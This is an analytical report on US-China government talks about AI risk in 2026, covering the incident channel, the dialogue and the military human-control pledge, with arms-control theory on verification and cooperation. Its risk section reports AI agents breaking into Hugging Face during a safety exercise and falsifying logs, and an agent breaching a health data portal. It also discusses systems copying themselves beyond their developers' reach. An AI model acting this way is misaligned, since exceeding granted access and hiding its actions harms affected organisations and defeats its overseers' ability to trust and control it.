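# US-China talks on AI risk: what rival governments can agree, and what earlier confidence-building measures show

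## What the talks are about and what has been agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants to be ahead of the other, but both say they worry about the harm AI could do by accident, in the wrong hands or in a war. Their governments have discussed these dangers from time to time since 2023, under Joe Biden and then Donald Trump in the United States and under Xi Jinping in China.

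As of early December 2026, the talks have produced two arrangements and some spoken promises. Both arrangements date from a September summit in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments announced after the summit an incident channel, which either can use to contact the other about an AI incident. They also agreed on a government dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. The White House uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for both, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not mean a system that exceeds humans at everything.

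The promises came from a meeting in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a surprise because he had long argued that regulation would help China win.

How these measures would work remains unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Even less is known about the guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep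 humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has said publicly how the military promise would work or be monitored. Officials may have settled some of these questions in private, but there is no public evidence that they have.

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, put the next round on 27 November, but no public account of that round seems to have followed. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump and Xi confirmed in September that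 they would meet again at a summit in the United States. That summit, the Group of 20 (G20) meeting in Florida on 14 and 15 December, gives them another chance to add detail.

### The record by date

- **Woodside, near San Francisco, November 2023:** Biden and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- **Geneva, May 2024:** delegations from the two governments hold the first round.
- **Lima, November 2024:** Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.
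- **Beijing, 13–15 May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue on AI between their governments.
- **Washington, September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue's next meeting and on the incident channel.
- **Shenzhen, 19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces the series back to the 2023 meeting and describes Geneva as the first intergovernmental round. The Beijing dates come from the Chinese government's own account, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Xi-Trump meeting fruitful* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the AI agreement from that visit a few days later, on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the date of the Shenzhen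 meeting.

Formal delegations from the two governments did not discuss AI for some 28 months after Geneva, while the technology changed a great deal. Officials held the next round shortly before the Washington summit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), published while that round was in preparation, described it as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration.

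### Four kinds of risk

Officials tend to speak of "risks" without saying which ones, but their scattered remarks and those of analysts who follow the talks suggest four. Each, at its most severe, is a catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI causes very large harm through misuse, accident, military escalation or loss of human control.

One risk is misuse by third parties. A criminal gang with no tie to either government, for example, might use a capable model to find flaws in a bank's software and empty its accounts. The South China Morning Post (2026) reports that the spread of powerful systems has increased concern about misuse in both countries. The two governments could probably cooperate most readily on this risk, since neither gains from such crimes, but discussion of it quickly turns to accusation. In November, Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese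 models, and he concluded that American labs must stay ahead.

Autonomous systems can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, may do something along the way that nobody asked for. In the best-known case, in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes the case in a report on the incident channel. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, gave VOA a simpler example of what the two governments might worry about, an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

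Military escalation here means AI helping to start a war or make one worse. Suppose a system mistakes a fishing boat for a missile launcher and recommends a strike, and an officer with a minute to decide agrees. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, fears roughly this. He argued in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless someone has defined which decisions stay with people. He also conceded that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could trigger or prolong a war. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to write rules against a sequence of events that nobody has worked out.

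Loss of control goes further than an accident, because people can no longer stop the system by switching it off. This could happen if, for example, the system has copied itself to computers that its developer does not run. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control", though he did not say what he meant. Concern about this risk is based more on argument, and less on actual cases, than concern about the other three. The Hugging Face agents show that a system can act against its developers' wishes and hide what it has done, but not that it can escape their control permanently.

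All of these harms can cross borders, because computer networks connect the two countries and software running in one can harm a company in the other. A third country, Australia, has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely reason to use the new channel would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

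Engineers at a Chinese power company who find an American AI agent in their network cannot tell from the break-in alone whether a laboratory made a mistake or an intelligence service gave an order. If Beijing mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates, a software fault becomes a crisis between two nuclear powers. An early call from Washington could prevent that if Beijing believes it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should be informed quickly if an incident involved nuclear command-and-control systems, the equipment they would use to order a nuclear strike.

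### Warnings and limits

This report distinguishes between two kinds of agreement. A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk of war or accident by making each side's conduct clearer or more predictable, without limiting its weapons or technology. An *arms control* agreement limits which weapons or capabilities a state may build, hold or use.

If a state promises, for example, to warn its rival before every missile test, it can keep all its missiles and build more. The rival still benefits, because when a missile appears on its radar, it can check the launch against the notice and need not suspect an attack. Breaking the promise is also hard to hide, since the rival can see the launch.

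Now suppose the state promises to own no more than a hundred missiles. It may want more, and its rival cannot search every place where missiles could be hidden. By secretly keeping twenty extra, the state would gain an advantage. The rival will therefore want *verification*, a way for one side to check that the other keeps an agreement, such as inspectors or satellites.

Like the promise to warn, the dialogue and the incident channel do not limit what an American or Chinese laboratory may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure and help both governments understand what advanced systems might do.

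The Shenzhen promise is harder to classify. It is a *human-control pledge*, a statement that people, not AI, will make a given class of military decisions. Taken literally, it is arms control, because it limits how a state may use its weapons. But it has no published text and no means of checking compliance, so for now it only states an intention. The "joint guardrails" could become either kind of agreement, or neither.

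The talks also differ in who takes part. In an *official dialogue*, or Track 1, government delegations speak for their states. In an *unofficial dialogue*, or Track 2, scholars, scientists and former officials can suggest ideas without committing their governments. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described an informal network of such meetings on AI at universities and think tanks in the weeks before the Washington summit. Diplomats use the term Track 1.5 for meetings that serving officials join in a private capacity. China and Australia have a standing forum of this type. Its session in Sydney on 4 December drew around 40 officials, business people, academics and journalists, according to Global Times' *China-Australia dialogue highlights efforts to consolidate improving ties, deepen cooperation* (2026).

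Most of what outsiders know about official meetings comes from *readouts*, each government's own published account. After the Washington summit, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further, which politely avoids agreeing. This difference over a name is a reason to be careful with any promise that only one government has described, such as the Shenzhen pledge. VOA noted that the pledge appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese ministry's account, according to the Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems.

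### How close the two countries are

The September round was to cover the risks of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. The United States leads in these, but estimates of how far depend on the measure and the source. Trump has said that the country is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", as VOA quoted him. Bessent, talking about chips rather than models, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind", in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither remark is a measurement of the lead in models, and both come from an administration with a policy to defend. McGuire judges more cautiously that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which is probably the safer view to work with.

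That belief is a large part of why neither government is keen on restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is one year. If American laboratories paused for six months to improve their safeguards while Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by half. The same pause would hardly matter if the lead were ten years. So the smaller the lead, the more Washington needs to be sure that Beijing is pausing too, and the more it would have to rely on verification that does not yet exist.

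Beijing has its own reason to hesitate. If both countries paused for six months and kept their word, China would be as far behind at the end as it was at the start. A government that expects to catch up soon will not find that attractive. It may also suspect that the United States is interested in safety partly because it wants to keep its lead.

The competition over chips complicates the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Governments sometimes respond to such moves with *linkage*, making progress on one issue depend on another, for example by refusing to hold AI talks until chip restrictions are eased. Bessent insisted that the human-control pledge had nothing to do with the competition. He may be right,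 but either government could still decide to link the two.

The agreements still possible are those that don't affect the US lead in AI. A phone call about a runaway AI agent, for example, neither reduces that lead nor stops China from closing the gap. McGuire thinks the modest results of the Washington summit may already be close to the most the two governments can agree to.

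## When rivals can keep an agreement that nobody enforces

If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue and a court can make the company pay. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement. An agreement between them on AI will last only while each government thinks keeping it is worth more than breaking it.

The two governments do not have to trust each other to keep an agreement. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, made the classic case for cooperation between enemies in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), when Washington and Moscow were building up their nuclear forces. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they thought that such enemies still shared three aims: avoiding a war that neither had chosen, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence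 if war came anyway. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" broadly, to include unspoken restraint and steps that one side takes alone as well as treaties.

*The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, explains the idea using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. It calls military preparation, and even war, "nonzero-sum". In a zero-sum game such as poker, one player can win only what the others lose. Two nuclear powers can both lose, so both can gain by avoiding the loss. Both can also gain by avoiding an AI accident that one government might mistake for an attack.

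### The security dilemma

A shared interest is often not enough to make rivals cooperate. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explained why states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem he called the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so other states had reason to worry whatever Britain intended. AI that finds flaws in software raises a similar problem, because a government can use it to repair its own networks or to break into its rival's.

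Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up where it started. The memo recommended building. It never mentioned the option of neither side building, which would have saved both of them the money.

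Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

How hard it is for rivals to keep an unenforced agreement depends above all on what happens to a side that holds back while the other doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Much of the disagreement over restraint in AI is similarly about how bad it would be if China were ahead for a while.

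Officials who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a would-be aggressor had cause to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection was evidence of aggressive intent. But officials who do understand the dilemma can make the opposite mistake, because they still may not know which sort of rival they face. British leaders in the 1930s, thinking of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

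### Why a state would keep a promise to warn

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks hopeless if the two sides meet only once, but less so if they expect to meet again.

Suppose two states promise to warn each other when one of their AI systems causes an incident that could affect the other. In each period, one of them, chosen at random, has such an incident. A warning harms the state that gives it by an amount *c*, through embarrassment and disclosed secrets, and prevents damage *b* to the other state. If one side discovers that the other kept silent, it may end the arrangement, and then neither ever warns again.

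In a single period, a selfish state would stay silent, because it would pay *c* and get nothing back. Over many periods, though, it has an even chance each time of paying *c* or receiving *b*, and so gains (*b* − *c*)/2 on average. Future gains count for less than present ones. If *d* is the weight on the next period, a gain two periods away counts for *d*², and so on. These weights add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). Future cooperation is therefore worth

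*V* = [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*b* − *c*)/2.

A side that stays silent avoids *c* now but risks losing *V*. If *q* is the chance that the other side discovers the silence and ends cooperation, the expected loss is *qV*. Warning is therefore at least as good as silence if *c* is at most *qV*.

If *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the average gain is 4 per period, the weights add up to 9, and *V* is 36. The state should then warn if *q* is at least 2/36, or about 6%. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a warning about an AI incident hurts the sender or helps the recipient. But when honesty requires little sacrifice and the arrangement is valuable, even a small risk of discovery can be enough to justify a warning. A rival that has suffered damage is also likely to investigate, although tracing the damage to its source may take time.

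Now suppose the promise is not to build some powerful system, and that cheating would gain a state 50. If *V* were still 36, no value of *q* would be high enough, because even a state certain to be caught would gain 50 and lose only 36. But a broader agreement would also raise *V*. If it were worth 10 per period to each side, *V* would be 90, and *q* would have to be about 56%. That might be possible, but it would require far better detection than the promise to warn does.

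Jervis advises breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has cooperated before risking more, and it loses little if the other has not.

Discovery matters only if the injured side acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank making a case against arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Washington discovered half of all silences but ended cooperation over only one in ten of those, *q* would be 5%, just too low. The institute's claim about American habits is sweeping, but the reluctance is easy to understand, because the injured side would also give up its own 36 by ending the arrangement.

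Both sides must also know what counts as a violation. When Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, proposed arms control without agreements, a critic in The New York Review of Books raised this problem. Without agreed terms, it is hard to know what each side has promised, let alone check that it complies. The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions has the same weakness because it has no published text.

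### What inspectors would see

A government that wants a better chance of catching violations can ask to send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most attempts at arms control fail over inspections. They say fear of cheating cannot explain the failures by itself, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in. They think states refuse because inspectors would see too much.

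In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with an arms build-up, sanctions or an attack. For an agreement to hold, inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns for military advantage than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors would have to visit six of a country's ten weapons sites to deter cheating, but the inspecting state could plan a crippling attack after seeing four. No number of visits would then satisfy both governments. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

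If inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection there reveals an attempt to cheat at once, so the other side can respond just as it would have done without an agreement, and the cheat gains nothing extra. In the example where cheating gained 50, even certain discovery did not deter it because the cheat already has the 50 when the other side finds out.

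Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. The most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspections because he feared being overthrown. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting his opponents. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

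Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the ships and nobody had to admit inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections to keep watch on Germany. Britain refused them, partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had and shaken French confidence in Britain's promise to help against a German attack.

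Cold War governments also worried that inspections would be used to spy. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts an exchange in which the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would do this, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that you cannot stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. In the early 1980s, American negotiators in talks on intermediate-range missiles proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but officials in Washington later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

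These cases make it hard to dismiss the trade-off. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and officials on several sides described the problem in their own papers. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive. The missile treaty is weaker evidence than it looks because Moscow became more relaxed about inspections around the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and his wish for an agreement may have influenced how he judged the risk.

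Governments also have other reasons to refuse. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), points out that states negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament or stability. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true in principle, but it assumes that the rival would agree to stay inferior.

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military value, because they are not large objects that look different from civilian ones. The theory suggests that limits on AI would also be hard to verify, since an AI model is software too, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to check a limit might learn how to copy it. A promise to warn of an incident needs much less access, because the government that has the incident decides what to disclose.

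### Why a valuable agreement can take longer to reach

In the repeated game, a higher *V* makes a promise easier to keep. Fearon accepts this but adds that two states must first agree on terms, and the longer they expect the agreement to last, the more reason each has to bargain hard over those terms.

His model has two stages. The states first choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, so they wait for each other to give in. Once one does, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each is tempted to cheat. While they wait, they go without the benefits of cooperation. But if both care a great deal about the future, they hold out for longer, because each state's advantage from getting its favourite deal adds up over many years, while another year of delay matters relatively little.

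In Fearon's example, getting one's own way is 20% better than giving in, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest outcome his model allows, the two sides have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If the discount rate in his formula falls to 2%, so that leaders care more about the future, that chance drops to about 18% and the average wait rises from one year to five.

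The side that would lose less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it tends to get better terms. But a lopsided agreement is harder to keep, because the side with worse terms has more reason to cheat.

Trade talks fit this account well. In the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff negotiations in the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the US-Soviet talks that led to the missile agreements of 1972, the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. By then, satellites had already made cheating easier to detect.

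Fearon acknowledges that his model lets states choose between only two deals, whereas real negotiators can split the difference. In models that allow such compromises, negotiators who know what the other side wants usually agree at once. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, which fairly describes Washington and Beijing. Fearon also had no good way to measure how much leaders care about the future, so he relied on broad comparisons, such as border disputes that drag on for decades and currency deals that governments settle quickly.

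*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes the same tension between the benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms, and traces it back to Schelling. The tension would be acute in any agreement to limit frontier models. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would want to wait until it had caught up, and neither side would give way easily on a choice that could matter for decades. A promise to warn each other of incidents involves smaller disputes, such as which incidents count and how much to disclose.

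Fearon also warns against judging from the talks that take place, because states bargain seriously mainly when they think they could enforce the result. Otherwise, he expects them to discuss how to monitor an agreement, avoid negotiating, or make vague commitments for political reasons. Trump's "joint guardrails" could be such a vague commitment, or a framework for more serious bargaining.

### Leaders, agencies, companies and the hope of winning

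All of this assumes that each country is a single player that lasts and keeps the same aims. Jervis doubted this from the start, writing that even committed leaders cannot bind their successors. If there is a 10% chance in each period that a new leader will drop the promise to warn, the weight on the next period in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.81, *V* falls from 36 to about 17, and the necessary *q* doubles to about 12%, but the promise survives. If a leader who expected to leave soon gave the next period a weight of only 0.3, however, *V* would be less than 2, and even certain discovery would not make a warning worthwhile. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the value he places on cooperation after that date matters a great deal.

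In her later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. So an unstable government is not always a bad partner, although it may be one for an agreement that depends on a long future.

Disobedient agencies pose a different problem, because they can make a government break a promise it meant to keep. A military command might hide an AI accident from its own leaders, for instance. The other government would see only that no report came, and could end the arrangement in response. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such false alarms, but they note that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

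One answer is to be more forgiving. If each side ended cooperation after only half of the silences it discovered, it would have to discover about 11% of them, instead of 6%, for the agreement to hold. That leaves plenty of room for mistakes in the example, but an agreement where cheating brought a large gain would leave much less.

Agencies also have interests of their own. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders came to think that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide its waste and incompetence. If security services in Washington or Beijing resist sharing information about AI, their leaders will have to work out whether sharing it would harm the country or only the agency.

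Private companies fit the theory even less well. They build and run most of the leading AI systems, and will often learn about an incident before their governments do. A company bears much of the cost of disclosure, in lost customers and perhaps lawsuits, but gets little of the benefit of good relations with a foreign power. Suppose disclosure would cost a company 2, and it receives a twentieth of the 36 that cooperation is worth to its country. Keeping quiet would save it 2 and lose it at most 1.8, so it would not disclose even if discovery were certain. Its government would have to change those incentives, for example by fining companies that fail to report incidents.

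However, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites run by civilian firms with no role in security, because inspectors would find fewer military secrets there. The nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. AI companies that also work for the armed forces would not offer this advantage.

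Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma. Almost all technology has civilian and military uses, and states want to limit military competition without losing the civilian benefits. A very broad ban can make compliance easier to check, but it may sacrifice too many of those benefits. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have made limits on their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted that, and a ban on all advanced AI would face much the same objection.

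The hardest case for the theory is a race that one side expects to win outright, because cooperation in the repeated game depends on each side still needing the other in the next period. In a June 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The historian Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials of the time preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine. Fearon instead reads the memo as an argument for holding out until Moscow offered better terms. On either reading, the United States saw a reason to wait, although the Soviet Union would last another 36 years.

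An American official who thinks AI will soon give the United States a permanent advantage could reason as Dulles did, and so could a Chinese official who expects China to overtake the United States. If a government sees a one-in-five chance in each period of winning the race and no longer needing its rival's help, *V* in the example falls to about 10, and *q* must rise to about 19%. The government could still keep a promise to warn its rival, because even if it expects to win, it does not want an accident to start a war before it does. It probably would not keep a promise to stop building, since that would mean giving up the victory it expects.

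## Official dialogue: what delegations exchange and what interrupts it

Before two governments can warn each other of AI accidents, they have to agree on what counts as an accident and whom to call. Presidents usually leave these details to the delegations in an official dialogue.

A dialogue starts with permission from the top to talk. Without it, an American official who discussed AI risks with Beijing would soon be accused of helping a rival. Bessent said in his New York speech of 10 November 2026 that he had begun the talks at Trump's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

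Each government then chooses an agency to lead, and the two sides work out an agenda. UDN reported that American and Chinese officials met several times, online and in person, to go over the agenda, topics and participant list for the round planned for November.

At the meeting, the delegations may explain which risks worry them, which rules their companies have to follow and what they would like the other side to do. Neither has to hand over a model or any code. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to describe how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. He called this "the low-hanging fruit" in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

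Afterwards, the officials report to their leaders and prepare the next meeting. This follow-up matters in AI because what a delegation learns about the other side's models and rules may be out of date within months.

### How the lead agency shapes the talks

Officials can make promises only about things they control. A diplomat can explain a government's position on chip exports but usually cannot change it. A finance minister can discuss how to protect banks from hackers but cannot promise how the army will use AI. So when a government chooses who will lead its delegation, it also decides much of what they can usefully discuss.

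In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the AI talks for the United States, and the foreign ministry led them for China. In 2026 trade negotiators lead them instead, Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China.

China's foreign ministry now seems to have little to do with the details. A commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, announced on 24 September that the two sides had held AI talks and would handle the follow-up within their trade consultations, according to the Chinese news site 每经网. Two weeks later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported.

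This arrangement helps because the trade teams meet often (the September session was their eighth round) and their leaders have direct access to the two presidents. But it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips, where either side can more easily offer progress on one in return for a concession on another.

Bessent's job as Treasury secretary has influenced what he wants to discuss. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their systems, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The risk to banks gives Bessent good reason to ask China about criminals and hackers.

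In May, when CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, he answered that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. By November, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new restrictions on China's access to chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He Lifeng therefore has to discuss AI safety with Bessent, whose department helped write the rules that Beijing objects to.

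This forum is poorly suited to military questions. Neither lead commands any forces, so a serious discussion of AI in nuclear command would have to include the Pentagon and the Chinese military. Yet Bessent has been the main public source for the Shenzhen pledge on military decisions. If no defence officials helped negotiate it, that might be one reason it has no published text.

### Geneva, May 2024

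Biden and Xi authorized the first round of talks when they met at Woodside in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

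In its readout, the White House called the discussion candid and constructive. It said the Americans had explained their approach to AI safety, argued that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks as in-depth, professional and constructive. Its delegation had argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and taken a stern position on American restrictions against China's AI industry.

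Each side used part of the meeting to complain about the other. Washington objected to how Beijing used AI, while Beijing objected to American efforts to stop it from getting better AI. The delegates could do little about either complaint, since American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation.

The meeting produced no agreement, no joint statement and no date for another round. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping poorer countries to develop AI, but no public evidence links this to the Geneva talks. The main result of the talks was probably that each government heard the other's priorities directly.

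Neither side formally ended the talks. In August 2024, after a visit by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, Beijing said that a second round would follow at an appropriate time. By then Biden had withdrawn from the presidential election and his officials had less than five months left in office, so Chinese negotiators had little reason to work out terms with them. In December, Washington widened its chip restrictions and Beijing retaliated by banning exports of several critical minerals to the United States. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and a trade war followed.

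No second round took place, most plausibly because time was short and the dispute over technology was worsening. The modest results of the first round cannot have helped, because they left a new administration with no promise or unfinished text to drop.

### The revival in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. At about the same time, Bessent told CNBC that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in the technology. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". This approach conflicts with Beijing's idea of a dialogue between equals.

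For some months little else became public. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, expected the September talks to cover frontier models, the theft of intellectual property and the risks of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Both governments would like to keep dangerous models away from criminals, but on intellectual property one side is mostly accusing the other.

The teams met in New York on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting about trade between He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and mentions AI only in its final sentence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side used this meeting to propose that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The presidents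 endorsed an incident channel later that week. It is hard to imagine mid-level diplomats getting a proposal to that point within days.

At the same summit, the presidents set up the forum that Washington calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Sources disagree about which meeting was the first. Fudan University counts Geneva, and the commerce ministry counts New York. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency published in The Express Tribune, puts the first talks in November. They are probably counting different series: the dialogue that Biden and Xi set up, the AI talks within the trade consultations, and the forum that Trump and Xi created in September.

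Officials moved so quickly in September that they had no time to work out details, someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The same person said the two countries would take up specific questions in November. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the account's suggestions for that agenda. The two sides would first define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Finally, they would place AI in a broader framework in which more countries have a say.

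Bessent's list is partly similar. He has said that future discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. He and Yuyuan Tantian both start from dangers that threaten both countries. A broader framework will be harder to agree on. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control it.

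In May Bessent talked of spreading American practices to everybody else, but in his speech of 10 November he talked of exchanging testing practices. The new wording at least leaves open the possibility of Americans learning something from Chinese testers, though he may simply have been more polite because of his audience. He was speaking at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, where the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. Xie asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026), published by 凤凰网, the website of a Hong Kong broadcaster.

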